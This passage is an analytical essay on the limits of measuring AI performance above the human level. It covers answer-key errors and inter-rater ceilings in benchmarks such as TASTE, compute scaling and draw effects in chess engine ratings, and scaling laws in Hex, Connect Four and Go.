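Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that this problem grows as AI improves. Only hard questions still separate the best systems, and such questions take rare expertise to write and more often have disputed answers. The ranking therefore depends on the questions with the least reliable answer keys. If a 1,000-question test has 50 wrong answers in its key, all among the 200 hardest questions, the error rate is only 5% overall but 25% among the hard questions.

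Their evidence that good evaluators are scarce comes from pay records for over 1,000 professionals at micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI work. These workers earned more per hour there than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. The figures support the claim of scarcity, but they don't measure how often the evaluators are wrong. Their formal model of benchmark quality assumes, without deriving it, that each further step in difficulty costs more than the last.

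### Agreement between experts

When researchers have no independent way to check an answer key, they usually measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often experts working separately reach the same verdict. This figure limits what a benchmark score can show. A system can still score above it, although benchmark reports often present it as a human ceiling.

Take a test that asks which of two options is better. If two experts are each right with probability h and their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

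agreement = h² + (1 − h)²

Agreement of 77% then implies that each expert is right about 87% of the time. If one expert writes the key, the other matches it 77% of the time and a perfect judge 87%. A system can therefore beat the agreement rate by being right more often than the experts, but to score above 87% it would have to reproduce the key writer's mistakes.

The result changes if experts share their mistakes. Suppose a common fashion leads them all to the same wrong answer in a fifth of cases, and they judge the rest correctly. They agree with each other 100% of the time, but a perfect judge scores 80% when graded against their answers.

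A system can also appear to outperform experts because it is compared with their average while they are compared with each other. *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI rates the quality of scientific figures. Pairs of human raters came within one point of each other 71.5% of the time, while an AI agent came within one point of the raters' average 93.4% of the time. These numbers aren't comparable, because averaging cancels out part of each rater's error and makes the average easier to match than a single rater's score. If rating errors were independent and normally distributed, a fourth rater no better than the other three would come within a point of their average about 81% of the time. The paper warns against reading the agent's result on captions as superhuman, since human raters came within a point of each other only 52.5% of the time there. A fair comparison would score the agent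 and a human rater against the same average, with that human's ratings left out of it.

### TASTE

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to build an answer key from disputed judgements. It tests whether AI models can tell good AI safety research proposals from weaker ones. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them assessed each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

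The researchers' initial preferences agreed with those of held-out colleagues only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone did not improve overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was higher, at 68%, for judgements that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

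That estimate compares the key with scores drawn at random from the two researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the key writer. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which a single other researcher had scored both proposals. Neither figure determines the ceiling, because the formula that gives 87% assumes two equally good experts, and the key writers, who were selected for confidence, may have been better judges than their colleagues. If the colleagues were right 80% of the time, agreement of 77% would mean that the key was right 95% of the time.

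The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the key on 60% of pairs. Nearly all the others scored within the range expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 was also the only model that consistently improved with more test-time compute, rising from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. The scores have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so they are weak evidence for ranking the models.

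Models fell short partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. For the 18 pairs that shared a question, hiding that question raised models' accuracy by 17 points.

A model with better judgement than the experts could score this close to 50% only if the experts' shared preferences have almost nothing to do with the quality of the research. Such a model would sometimes disagree with the key, but if the key is right 87% of the time, the model would still match it 87% of the time. TASTE can't rule out that the preferences are almost unrelated to quality, because its key records only what researchers preferred, not how the proposed studies would turn out.

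### Grading beyond the experts' own level

The most common remedy is to have experts recheck the disputed questions and keep only those they can agree on. GPQA did this from the start. Outside specialists matched the question writer's answer 65% of the time, or 74% after excluding clear mistakes that the specialists later recognised. Developers usually report scores on the Diamond subset, which keeps questions on which the specialists agreed.

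Agreement filters make a test cleaner but leave it with fewer and easier cases. For proposals written for different questions, TASTE's two-point rule raised agreement from 64% to 79% but cut the number of comparisons from 914 to 147. The rule removes the close calls, where a system with better judgement than the experts would be most likely to differ from them. SWE-bench Verified also shows that one round of cleaning may not be enough.

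Automatic checks don't need a human grader, but they still depend on a person to specify the task correctly. The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified ran as written and still rejected working programs. Similarly, a computer-checked proof solves the intended problem only if the formal statement expresses that problem correctly. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests AI on 68 open problems. AI translated 18 of them into formal language, and Epoch AI cautions that those translations may contain errors. Experiments can settle questions on which experts disagree, but experimental results, such as the protein structures used to grade predictions, also contain errors.

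Later outcomes can also show that a system was right when the experts were wrong. *TastyBench* applies this to research taste. It ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations and asks models to predict the order, so no panel has to agree on which paper is better. But citations take time to accumulate, and famous authors and fashionable subjects attract more of them. A system that predicts citations well may have learned only what researchers like to cite. Proposals that nobody carries out have no outcomes, so it is hard to show that a rejected idea would have been better.

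Experts can also grade finished work without writing a key first. According to Harvard FAS, two or three referees reviewed each question in the second batch of First Proof, a set of ten research-level mathematics problems, using four grades from essentially flawless to rejected. Referees can accept answers that the problem's author never thought of, but what counts as a pass is open to dispute. Howlett (2026) gives the best model's result as "six or seven" out of ten in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

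In a blind comparison, judges see two pieces of work without knowing who or what produced them, and choose the better one. If one piece is an expert's, judges can rate a system's work above it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI output with the published work of a leading political scientist and found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. A flaw in a study's design is usually easier to demonstrate than a poor choice of question, so part of this difference may come from what graders can recognise.

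Blind judging has a noise ceiling too. If judges can identify the better piece of work only 80% of the time, a system that is better in every comparison wins 80% of them. That corresponds to an Elo lead of about 240 points, and the lead will stay there until the difference in quality becomes easier for the judges to see.

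## Chess engines: ratings, draws and the value of doubled computing time

Chess avoids these grading problems because its rules determine the result of every game. By 2020, the best programs had kept improving for at least 14 years after overtaking the best human players, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. Enthusiasts have run millions of games between programs under controlled conditions, so there is an unusually detailed record of how much extra compute improves play above the human range.

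A chess program, or engine, chooses its move by looking ahead. It generates its own possible moves, the opponent's replies and so on, scores each position it reaches, and works back to the move with the best result against the best replies. The number of positions it searches per move is a natural measure of test-time compute, and on a fixed machine, thinking time measures much the same thing. The best-studied engine is Stockfish, a free, volunteer-developed program that regularly wins the main engine tournaments.

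### What a doubling buys

When two copies of Houdini 3, a leading engine in 2013, played each other, the one searching 4,000 positions per move came out 303 Elo points ahead of the one searching 2,000, which corresponds to a score of 85%. Each further doubling added less: 280 points, then 237, 208, 179, 156, 136, 134, 115 and 93. The last doubling, from about 2 million positions to 4 million, added 79 points, or a score of 61%. As compute increased a thousandfold, the Elo gain from each doubling fell by about three-quarters.

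The rating gain from each doubling had begun to shrink long before Houdini reached the top human level, and it continued to shrink with no abrupt change there. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives Magnus Carlsen's peak rating as 2882. If Houdini rated about 3,200 at the top of the series, it passed Carlsen's peak during the doubling from 256,000 to 512,000 positions. That doubling added 134 points, while the doublings before and after it added 136 and 115.

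The rating gain from extra search depends on the engine as well as the game. Lc0 relies on a large neural network that learned, by playing against itself, much of what Houdini has to find by searching. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* puts Lc0's rating above 2,200 when it evaluates a single position per move, without considering any of the opponent's replies. The rating reaches about 3,000 with 100 positions and nearly levels off beyond 10,000.

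Longer games show the same decline. *Experiments*, a collection of short articles on computer chess, reports matches in which Stockfish 9 played a copy of itself with twice as much time.

| Time for 40 moves | Games | Elo gain from doubling | Draws | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 1,000 | 109 | 55% | 5.1 |
| 30 seconds | 1,000 | 94 | 59% | 4.5 |
| 1 minute | 500 | 83 | 61% | 4.0 |
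| 2 minutes | 500 | 66 | 63% | 3.1 |
| 5 minutes | 200 | 46 | 65% | 2.3 |
| 10 minutes | 100 | 52 | 61% | 2.3 |
| 20 minutes | 100 | 45 | 67% | 2.3 |

The last column follows from the scores and draw rates. The samples at the slow end are small, and the final figure of 45 points has a margin of error of nearly 40 points either way. The gain clearly fell between 15 seconds and 5 minutes, but the matches can't show whether it then levelled off or kept falling.

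People have been extrapolating such curves for decades, with mixed results. Ken Thompson ran his engine Belle against itself at different search depths and found a steady gain of about 200 rating points for each extra ply, a move by one player. He and Joe Condon later found diminishing returns beyond seven plies. In 1990 Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded from self-play experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. That same year, the team behind the rival machine Deep Thought projected that searching 14 or 15 plies deep would bring a rating of 3400. Deep Thought's successor, Deep Blue, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Regan places its strength between the two projections.

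Depth is a poor unit for comparing engines from different periods, though. A search that discards only moves it can prove irrelevant multiplies its work about sixfold with each extra ply, according to Regan, while modern engines skip so many unpromising moves that the factor is below two. In Stockfish's *Useful data*, a page of the developers' measurements, version 10 needs to search about 338 times as many positions as version 17 to reach a depth of 49.

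### How draws pull ratings together

Part of the decline comes from how ratings treat draws. Almost everyone who studies chess believes that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw, although nobody has proved it. A player loses only after making one or more mistakes large enough to turn a drawn position into a lost one, and smaller inaccuracies don't change the result. As two engines improve, more of their games end in draws and the score moves toward 50%, even if one of them still makes far fewer mistakes.

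Stockfish's developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is clearly better, but its score of 58.5% corresponds to a lead of only 60 Elo points. Without the draws, the same wins and losses would give a lead of about 390.

Draws also limit the rating gap between two players. If a share d of the games are draws, the stronger player can score at most 1 − d/2, even if it wins all the others. The largest possible lead is 191 points at a draw rate of 50%, 35 points at 90%, and 3.5 points at 99%.

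Stronger play and more thinking time both raise the draw rate. In the databases that *Experiments* analyses, engines rated 3,300 or more drew 65% of their games when they had 4 minutes for 40 moves, and 75% when they had 40 minutes. Human players rated above 2,700 drew about 53%.

Engine testers have responded by changing the starting positions. Each game begins from an opening that gives White a clear advantage, and the two engines play each opening twice, once with each colour. The best openings lie near the border between a draw and a win for White. A stronger engine can then win with White and draw with Black, winning the pair 1½ to ½. Stefan Pohl, who compiles the most widely used collections, explains in *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024* that he took the positions from human games because many chess fans dislike artificial ones.

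The advantage can also be too large. If White wins both games of a pair, the score is 1–1, which is as uninformative as two draws. In *Unbalanced Human Openings released*, Pohl tried several levels of imbalance and chose positions that the engine Komodo evaluated at 0.80 to 0.89 pawns in White's favor, because they produced the widest spread of ratings. *UHO 2022 Openings released* advises testers to switch to milder openings if the draw rate drops below 45%.

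Even a carefully chosen set of openings wastes some games. In *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, a Stockfish user played 1,000 games between two copies of the engine, one searching 200,000 positions per move and the other 100,000. The copy with the larger search won 416, lost 122 and drew 462. The user concluded that about a quarter of the openings were so lopsided that this copy couldn't win the pair of games played from them, even with twice the search.

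A statistical model in *Properties of unbalanced openings using Bayeselo model* suggests that unbalanced openings would still let Stockfish's developers reach the same precision with half as many games, while a top tournament final would need only a quarter as many. As engines become more drawish, the model's draw rate approaches 100% from balanced openings but only 50% from well-chosen unbalanced ones.

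Kaufman (2021), in *Unbalanced Human Openings V2.00 released*, warned that if only some of a rating list's testers adopted the new unbalanced openings, a top engine's rating would depend largely on how many of its games used each kind of opening.

### Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14

The clearest evidence of how much draws distort the results comes from matches the Stockfish team ran between version 17 (September 2024) and version 14 (July 2021). The engines played 35,840 pairs of games from balanced openings at 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move, and another 35,840 pairs at 60 seconds per game plus 0.6 seconds per move.

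| Result for Stockfish 17 | 10-second games | 60-second games |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs won 2–0 | 3,139 | 1,196 |
| Pairs won 1½–½ | 16,012 | 12,279 |
| Level pairs | 16,073 | 22,234 |
| Pairs lost ½–1½ | 610 | 131 |
| Pairs lost 0–2 | 6 | 0 |
| Elo lead | 108 | 72 |
| Pair measure | 155 | 205 |

At six times the thinking time, the newer version's Elo lead shrank by a third because many pairs of games that it had been winning ended level. But it also lost far fewer pairs, 131 instead of 616.

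The developers therefore prefer a measure that leaves out the level pairs:

pair measure = 100 × log₁₀((2 × pairs won 2–0 + pairs won 1½–½) / (2 × pairs lost 0–2 + pairs lost ½–1½))

A pair won 2–0 counts twice as much as one won 1½–½ because it is a full point above parity rather than half a point. The weighted ratio of pairs won to pairs lost was about 36 to 1 in the fast games and 112 to 1 in the slower ones. On this scale, 100 points mean a tenfold ratio, while 400 Elo points mean tenfold odds, so the two numbers can be compared in direction but not in size.

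The team played the same matches from unbalanced openings. The Elo lead was 165 points in fast games and 164 in slower ones, while the pair measure rose from 185 to 221. With the same two programs and the same change of speed, the lead shrank, barely changed or grew, depending on the openings and the formula.

Time handicaps show, without any rating scale, that Stockfish 17's advantage over the older version did grow in slower games. The developers gave the older version more and more time to find where the two would be equal. It needed about 6 times as long as Stockfish 17 in fast games and about 16 times as long in slower ones. The second figure is an extrapolation, because Stockfish 17 still led at eightfold, the longest handicap in the published results. These ratios are compute-equivalent gains measured in test-time compute.

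It also shows that the newer version gains more from extra time. Stockfish 17 with 10 seconds is about as strong as Stockfish 14 with 60 seconds, and with 60 seconds it is about as strong as Stockfish 14 with 960. Six times the compute therefore improved the newer engine about as much as 16 times the compute improved the older one.

The same results show how much the older version gained from each doubling of its time. In fast games from balanced openings, quadrupling its time cut its Elo deficit from 108 points to 11, a gain of about 49 points per doubling. The table gives the equivalent figures for the other conditions.

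| Openings | Unit | Per doubling, 10-second games | Per doubling, 60-second games | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Elo | 49 | 26 | −46% |
| Balanced | Pair measure | 66 | 52 | −21% |
| Unbalanced | Elo | 62 | 38 | −39% |
| Unbalanced | Pair measure | 72 | 61 | −15% |

The value of doubling computing time fell by a fifth or less on the pair measure, but by nearly half when measured by Elo ratings from balanced openings. More than half of the apparent decline in Elo therefore comes from the way draws enter the rating.

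The rest seems to be real. Each doubling multiplied the older engine's ratio of pairs won to pairs lost by about 4.6 in fast games and about 3.3 in slower ones. The next doubling, from four to eight times the newer version's time, was also worth less on the pair measure in the slower games, by 13% from balanced openings and 16% from unbalanced ones.

It is less clear whether returns also fall as the software improves. Stockfish's developers played each version against a copy of itself with 20% more time. The extra time added about 31 points for version 5 and 29 for the far stronger version 17.1, with no clear trend in between. Both versions drew about half their games, so a difference in draw rates can't explain the similar gains. But when versions 7 to 15 all played one another in five-second games from unbalanced openings, the gain from 20% more time fell from 38 points to 25, with margins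 of error of 4 to 7 points.

### Leaving out the draws

A simpler way to deal with draws is to ignore them. Blass (2021) raised the idea on a computer chess forum in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has worked on the engine Komodo, replied that such ratings were already called WILO, for wins and losses. He added that under WILO, gains do not shrink as games get longer, and may grow.

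The Stockfish 17 matches support one of two possible readings of the claim, that the gap between two programs doesn't shrink in longer games, because the pair ratio tripled. This ratio isn't identical to the ratio of wins to losses, since each program wins one game in some level pairs, but the two should be close when games start from balanced openings.

If the claim means that extra time keeps its value, the Stockfish 9 matches contradict it. The copy with double time won about 5.1 games for each loss at the fastest speed, but only about 2.3 at the three slowest. Although the three slow matches total just 400 games, with roughly 99 wins and 43 losses, the 95% range for their ratio is about 1.6 to 3.3, well below the range of 4.0 to 6.5 for the fastest match. When draws are excluded, the rating gain from a doubling falls from about 280 points to 145, a 49% drop that is not much smaller than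 the 59% drop in ordinary Elo.

Another Stockfish test gives Kaufman at most weak support. An engine running on eight processor threads played a copy running on one. It led by 327 Elo points in 10-second games, with 1,606 wins and 15 losses, and by only 179 in 60-second games, with 476 wins and 3 losses. Its wins per loss rose from 107 to 159, but with only three losses, the true ratio in the 60-second games could be as low as about 50. Stockfish 9 won about four games per loss from one doubling at a similar speed. Three such doublings would give about 64 wins per loss, which is within the margin of error. The thread test also didn't include the even slower games in which Stockfish 9's advantage shrank most.

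### How far away is perfect play?

Stockfish 19 came out on 5 September 2026, according to NCM's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026). Stockfish's developers report that it gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18 and won more than three game pairs for each one it lost. The two previous releases each gained up to 46 points. The gain per release has therefore stayed steady, although the releases were 7 to 17 months apart.

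The best engines' ratings depend heavily on who measures them. Computer Chess Index (2026) rated Stockfish 18 at 3553 in 8-second games, 3627 in 60-second games and 3665 in games of over two minutes. In May, CCRL, a volunteer group that tests engines, listed the previous version, running on eight processors, at 3792 in blitz (CCRL, 2026). *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3829 in Chess324, which shuffles some of the pieces at the start, and 4093 in Fischer Random, another shuffled form of chess. The engine Reckless was 8 points ahead of it in Fischer Random and 7 behind in Chess324.

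None of these numbers is a rating on the human scale. Stockfish's developers say such a rating is almost impossible to measure, because a person would have to play enough games against the engine to get at least a handful of draws and wins.

Several people have tried to estimate the rating of perfect play. *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (Friedel, 2026) puts the ceiling at around 4000, arguing that an engine at this level could steer any game to a draw, but doesn't derive the number. A reader who had extrapolated the rise in draw rates around 2010 estimated 3800, and now thinks 3700 might be closer. In the forum thread *future of top engines*, one contributor guessed that a nearly perfect engine would be about 600 points above the best engines of the time, and another put the limit at 1,600.

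Regan's argument shows why the guesses differ so much. If an engine rated R can draw a share d of its games against any opponent at all, no opponent can score more than 1 − d/2 against it. The highest rating anyone can earn by playing it is therefore

R + 400 × log₁₀((1 − d/2) / (d/2))

An engine that could draw half its games against a perfect player would be at most 191 Elo points below the ceiling. The limit would be 512 points if it could draw one game in ten, and 920 if it could draw one in a hundred. Nobody knows what share of games an engine could draw, because chess has no perfect player to test against, unlike Hex on small boards. The engine might also need to vary its moves at random to prevent an opponent who knew its weaknesses from steering every game toward them.

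Chess engines could still have much room to improve even if the maximum possible rating is only slightly above their current ratings. Stockfish 17 led by only 72 points in 60-second games, but its opponent needed roughly 16 times the compute to close that gap. The last hundred points before perfect play could take far more compute than anyone will ever have.

Engines can be compared directly with perfect play in simple endgames, because computers have worked out the correct result of every position with up to seven pieces. The tables for six pieces are small enough for ordinary use, and an engine that can look up the answers stops making mistakes in those positions. The points it gains measure how many it was losing through its own mistakes.

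The tables added 14.5 Elo points to Stockfish 6 and 16.5 to Stockfish 9 in 10-second games. The gain dropped to about 7 with version 12, the first to evaluate positions with a neural network, and to 2.7 with version 15. For version 17.1 the measured effect was −1.3 points, with a margin of error of 1.5, so the tables made no detectable difference.

In small endgames, Stockfish is so close to the task ceiling that perfect knowledge no longer gains it measurable points, even when it has only seconds to calculate. It may still play some of these endgames imperfectly, since a mistake that leaves the result unchanged loses no points, and the time taken to look up positions may cancel a small benefit.

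### Handicap games

In games with a material handicap, draws don't protect the weaker side in the same way. An engine that starts without a knight would presumably lose against perfect play, so it can avoid losing only if its opponent makes mistakes. An engine that is better at creating difficulties for its opponent can overcome a larger handicap.

*Experiments* describes a tournament in which Stockfish 11 played 200 games against each of 30 engines, starting every game without a knight. It lost all 200 to a copy of itself with all its pieces and scored 0.7% against Komodo 14. It was about level with ProDeo, which finished with a rating of around 2,730 on the tournament's list, and beat the weakest engine, Ruffian 2, by 68.5% to 31.5%.

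The handicap also separated some of the leading engines. Against the weakened Stockfish, Houdini 6 scored 97%, Fire 7.1 scored 95% and Andscacs 92.5%. But a whole knight is too large a handicap for the very best engines, which all score close to 100%. A smaller handicap would separate them better.

The article's inference that most grandmasters would lose to Stockfish even with an extra knight holds only if the tournament's ratings match human ones, which is doubtful. Games between Stockfish and people at different handicaps would be a better test, and would also measure strength that ordinary games no longer reveal.

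### Better machines and better programs

Engine ratings over time reflect both faster computers and better software. Running programs from one period on machines from another helps separate the two effects.

Stockfish 8, released in 2016, would have had a rating of about 3,000 on a typical home computer from 1997, when IBM needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov. It would have matched Kasparov on a home computer from 1994. These estimates come from repeatedly halving the engine's speed, playing each slower version against the one before it, and adding up the rating losses. Games between versions of the same engine tend to exaggerate rating gaps, so the engine may have been even stronger on the old machines than estimated.

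The reverse experiment runs an old program on a new machine. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* first matched Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against Stockfish 14. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the match showed only that the gap was very large. Ratings can't measure the size of a gap when one side wins every game or when every game is a draw.

Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same period, good desktop processors became about eight times faster at running the engine. Giving the old version eight times the compute raised its rating by 189 Elo points. That is half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on the CCRL list, which includes many different engines, but only 30% of the 631-point gap in Stockfish's tests against its own earlier versions. The article therefore attributes 30–50% of the progress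 to hardware and the rest to software.

Measuring the contributions in compute avoids choosing between the two rating gaps. Hardware contributed a factor of 8 (three doublings) and software a factor of 32 (five doublings), so by this measure hardware accounts for three-eighths of the progress. However, all the games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the Stockfish 17 matches suggest that software's share would be larger in longer games.

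Over longer periods the software gains look even larger. Regan cites a 2014 test in which an engine on a smartphone easily beat one from ten years earlier on hardware fifty times as fast. In another match, a 2020 version of Stockfish without a neural network beat Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from 2005, even though both ran on a single core of the same machine and Fruit had 1,000 times as much computing time. Fifteen years of software progress were worth more than ten doublings of compute at that speed. Ronald de Man, who builds endgame tables, estimates that a single processor core became less than ten times faster over the same period.

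Czub (2025), in *The future of computer chess*, disputes the division between hardware and software, because many software advances had to wait for machines that could run them. Early chess computers, for example, had too little memory to store the positions they had already searched. De Man replies that Stockfish would have run well on a 2005 computer and beaten every engine of the time. Both can be right, because an old machine may be able to run a program that nobody could have developed on it.

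In a later part of *The future of computer chess*, John Kominek describes hardware and software as a causal loop that nobody can fully untangle. Stockfish is an engine for laptops and phones, but its developers test changes on volunteers' computers, which together amount to a supercomputer. They also used another strong engine's network to evaluate hundreds of billions of positions, then trained Stockfish 19's networks on them. A new version therefore benefits from a great deal of computing done before the game starts, none of which counts toward its clock time in a match between versions.

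## Hex and Go: measuring the distance from perfect play

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Draws are impossible. Chess has no perfect player, but a program called MoHex plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so researchers can see how ratings change as other programs approach and reach the task ceiling.

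### Constant returns, then none

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks were trained with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for chess, Go and shogi, in which a network plays against itself, uses search to find better moves than it would choose alone, and learns to imitate them. Jones saved 2,800 copies at different stages of training and rated them from the results of about 700 million games. Perfect play has an Elo rating of zero, so weaker programs have negative ratings.

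For each amount of training compute, Jones took the best rating that any copy had reached, and fitted one formula to all the board sizes:

rating = 510 × log₁₀(compute) − 430 × board width − 4,400

The fitted rating can't fall below that of random play or rise above zero, the rating of perfect play, so the curve has three parts. With very little compute, play stays random. Above a threshold, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 500 Elo points, until play is perfect and the curve goes flat.

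| Board | Rating of random play | Training compute for perfect play (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −240 | 1 × 10¹¹ |
| 5×5 | −780 | 7 × 10¹² |
| 7×7 | −1,320 | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 9×9 | −1,860 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |

Each step in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about 7. Jones says each step also widens the gap between random and perfect play by about 500 Elo points, but the fitted parameters behind the table give only 270.

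After 3 × 10¹⁴ operations of training, a program plays 7×7 Hex perfectly, and ten times more compute does not improve it. With the same amount of training, a 9×9 program is about 860 points short of perfect play, and ten times more compute adds 510 points. Since the method and compute are the same, the curve is flat on the smaller board because play is already perfect, not because the method is weak. The sloping part of the curve does not show that the plateau is near, although the measured curves bend more gradually than the formula, which has sharp corners by design.

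Single training runs also flatten, often for a different reason. A small network levels off below perfect play because it can't represent a stronger strategy, and a larger network trained with more compute plays better. Someone who saw only the small network's results could easily mistake its plateau for perfect play.

The curves were regular enough that formulas fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones, and the predictions improved with each board size Jones added. The curves had no sudden jumps, which might have appeared if programs had to discover a key idea before they could improve.

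### A game of random numbers

Jones compares these results with a toy model. Each player draws one random number for every unit of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two times out of three. In general, the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two players' compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds 400 Elo points.

The toy model suggests why Elo returns to compute might be constant. If more compute means trying more strategies and keeping the best, every doubling improves the odds of winning by the same factor. But the model has no ceiling, because a higher number is always possible, while in Hex nobody can improve on a perfect move. The model also matches the measured results only approximately. At 510 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, a program with twice its opponent's compute scores about 71%,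 compared with 67% in the model, and one with ten times the compute scores 95%, compared with 91%. Jones says the resemblance may be a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

Training compute and test-time compute could also replace each other. Jones gave 9×9 programs different amounts of search, from 1 to 512 positions per move. A program with ten times the training could reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the search, down to no look-ahead at all. Jones's explanation is that search has to improve only the current move, while training has to improve play in every position that might arise. Because training happens once and search is repeated at every move, extra training makes more sense for a program that will play many games.

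### Other games, and networks that got worse with size

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, repeated the exercise for Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five marbles and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They describe the results in terms of playing strength γ, defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. An Elo rating is 400 × log₁₀(γ), so a straight line on a chart of Elo against the logarithm of compute means that strength is a power of compute:

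γ ∝ compute^α

| Game | α | Elo gain per tenfold compute | Score against half the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 1.3 | 510 | 71% |
| Toy model | 1 | 400 | 67% |
| Connect Four | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
| Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |

Within each row, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of Elo points. But it multiplies strength itself, γ, by about 19 for a Hex program and only 3.5 for a Connect Four program, so measured by γ, returns could look increasing in Hex and diminishing in Connect Four. Neumann and Gros don't know why strength grows faster with compute in Hex. The cause could be the game or the design of the networks, since Jones made his networks both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros only made theirs wider.

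As in Hex, the line was straight until programs were close to perfect play. In a related test that varied network size, the Connect Four curve departed from a straight line only when programs were within about ten Elo points of a perfect solver. The Pentago benchmark was slightly less certain. It combined the strongest trained program, searching ten times as much as usual, with a four-terabyte table of perfect moves for the first half of the game.

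A developer gets these returns only by using compute efficiently. Neumann and Gros found that the best network size grew roughly as the 0.6 power of compute, and that it was most efficient to stop training a network long before it stopped improving. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero networks were much smaller than the best size implied by this trend, although the trend comes from far simpler games. Neumann and Gros also found that a network's error in predicting the solver's results was a poor guide to how playing strength would grow.

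In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained networks on two other games, Checkers and Oware (a game of capturing seeds). Ratings rose steadily with network size and then fell. Reaching perfect play can't explain the fall, because Oware networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings.

Their explanation starts with how often each position appears in training. In Checkers and Oware, pieces leave the board until few remain, so many different games converge on the same few endings, which become some of the most common positions in the training data. In Oware, large networks predicted the results of late positions better than small networks did, but they were worse on early positions, where good judgement matters more because a short search can usually handle an ending but not an opening. During training, the largest Oware network first improved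 on early positions and then got worse again.

Neumann and Gros suspect that the network forgot the openings because the estimated values of openings kept changing as play improved, while those of endings stayed fixed. This remains a hypothesis. The evidence is less clear in Checkers than in Oware, and simply removing late positions from the training data doesn't solve the problem. Still, in Oware the curve clearly turned down well below the task ceiling because of the training method.

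### Go ratings since AlphaGo

Go players place stones on a 19×19 grid to surround territory and capture enemy stones. White receives a few points for moving second, usually with an extra half point, so almost every game has a winner. Draws therefore don't compress top Go ratings as they do in chess. But the game has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, and nobody knows what perfect play is on a full board.

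DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the previous decade, 4–1 in 2016, and a later version beat the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017. Also in 2017, AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee. ELF OpenGo, a public program built on the same approach, won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. KataGo, a free program created by David Wu, then surpassed ELF OpenGo with a training method that used computing power far more efficiently.

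By a rough estimate, each doubling of training compute added an average of at least 160 Elo points to KataGo's strength in the later part of its main 2019–2020 training run. According to KataGo's documentation, the run overtook the program's previous version after 12 to 14 days and finished more than 700 Elo points above it. Hardware figures in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) imply that compute grew by a factor of 17 to 20 between that moment and the end of the run, which is a little over four doublings.

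Later gains may have been smaller. Of two KataGo networks from the following run, the one with about 7% more training data was roughly 10 points stronger, which would mean about 100 points per doubling of data. But a 10-point difference is too small to show that gains had shrunk. The program was still improving years later, and two strong new networks appeared on KataGo's training site in March and April 2026.

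Extra search also raises KataGo's rating a great deal. Wang and colleagues found that ratings rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of positions searched per move, for weak and strong networks alike. The best network of 2022 gained 325 points from searching 8 positions instead of one, and 1,762 from searching 512. Between 8 and 512 positions, the gain was about 240 points per doubling. For an older network, extending the line from 1,600 to 80,000 positions gives about 148 points per doubling.

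All these ratings come from games between Go programs, mostly versions of KataGo. According to KataGo's site, its ratings may be mildly inflated because its networks play only each other.

To place KataGo on the human rating scale, Wang and colleagues assumed that ELF OpenGo would win at least 90% of its games against the best human player, then added up the rating gaps between programs. They estimated the 2022 network's rating at about 2,740 without search, the level of a weak professional, and about 4,500 with 512 positions per move. The top human rating at the time was 3,845. The 90% assumption is generous, since a 20–0 record supports a win rate of only about 83% or higher at the usual 95% confidence level. The calculation also works only if rating gaps between programs carry over to games against people.

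### Handicap stones

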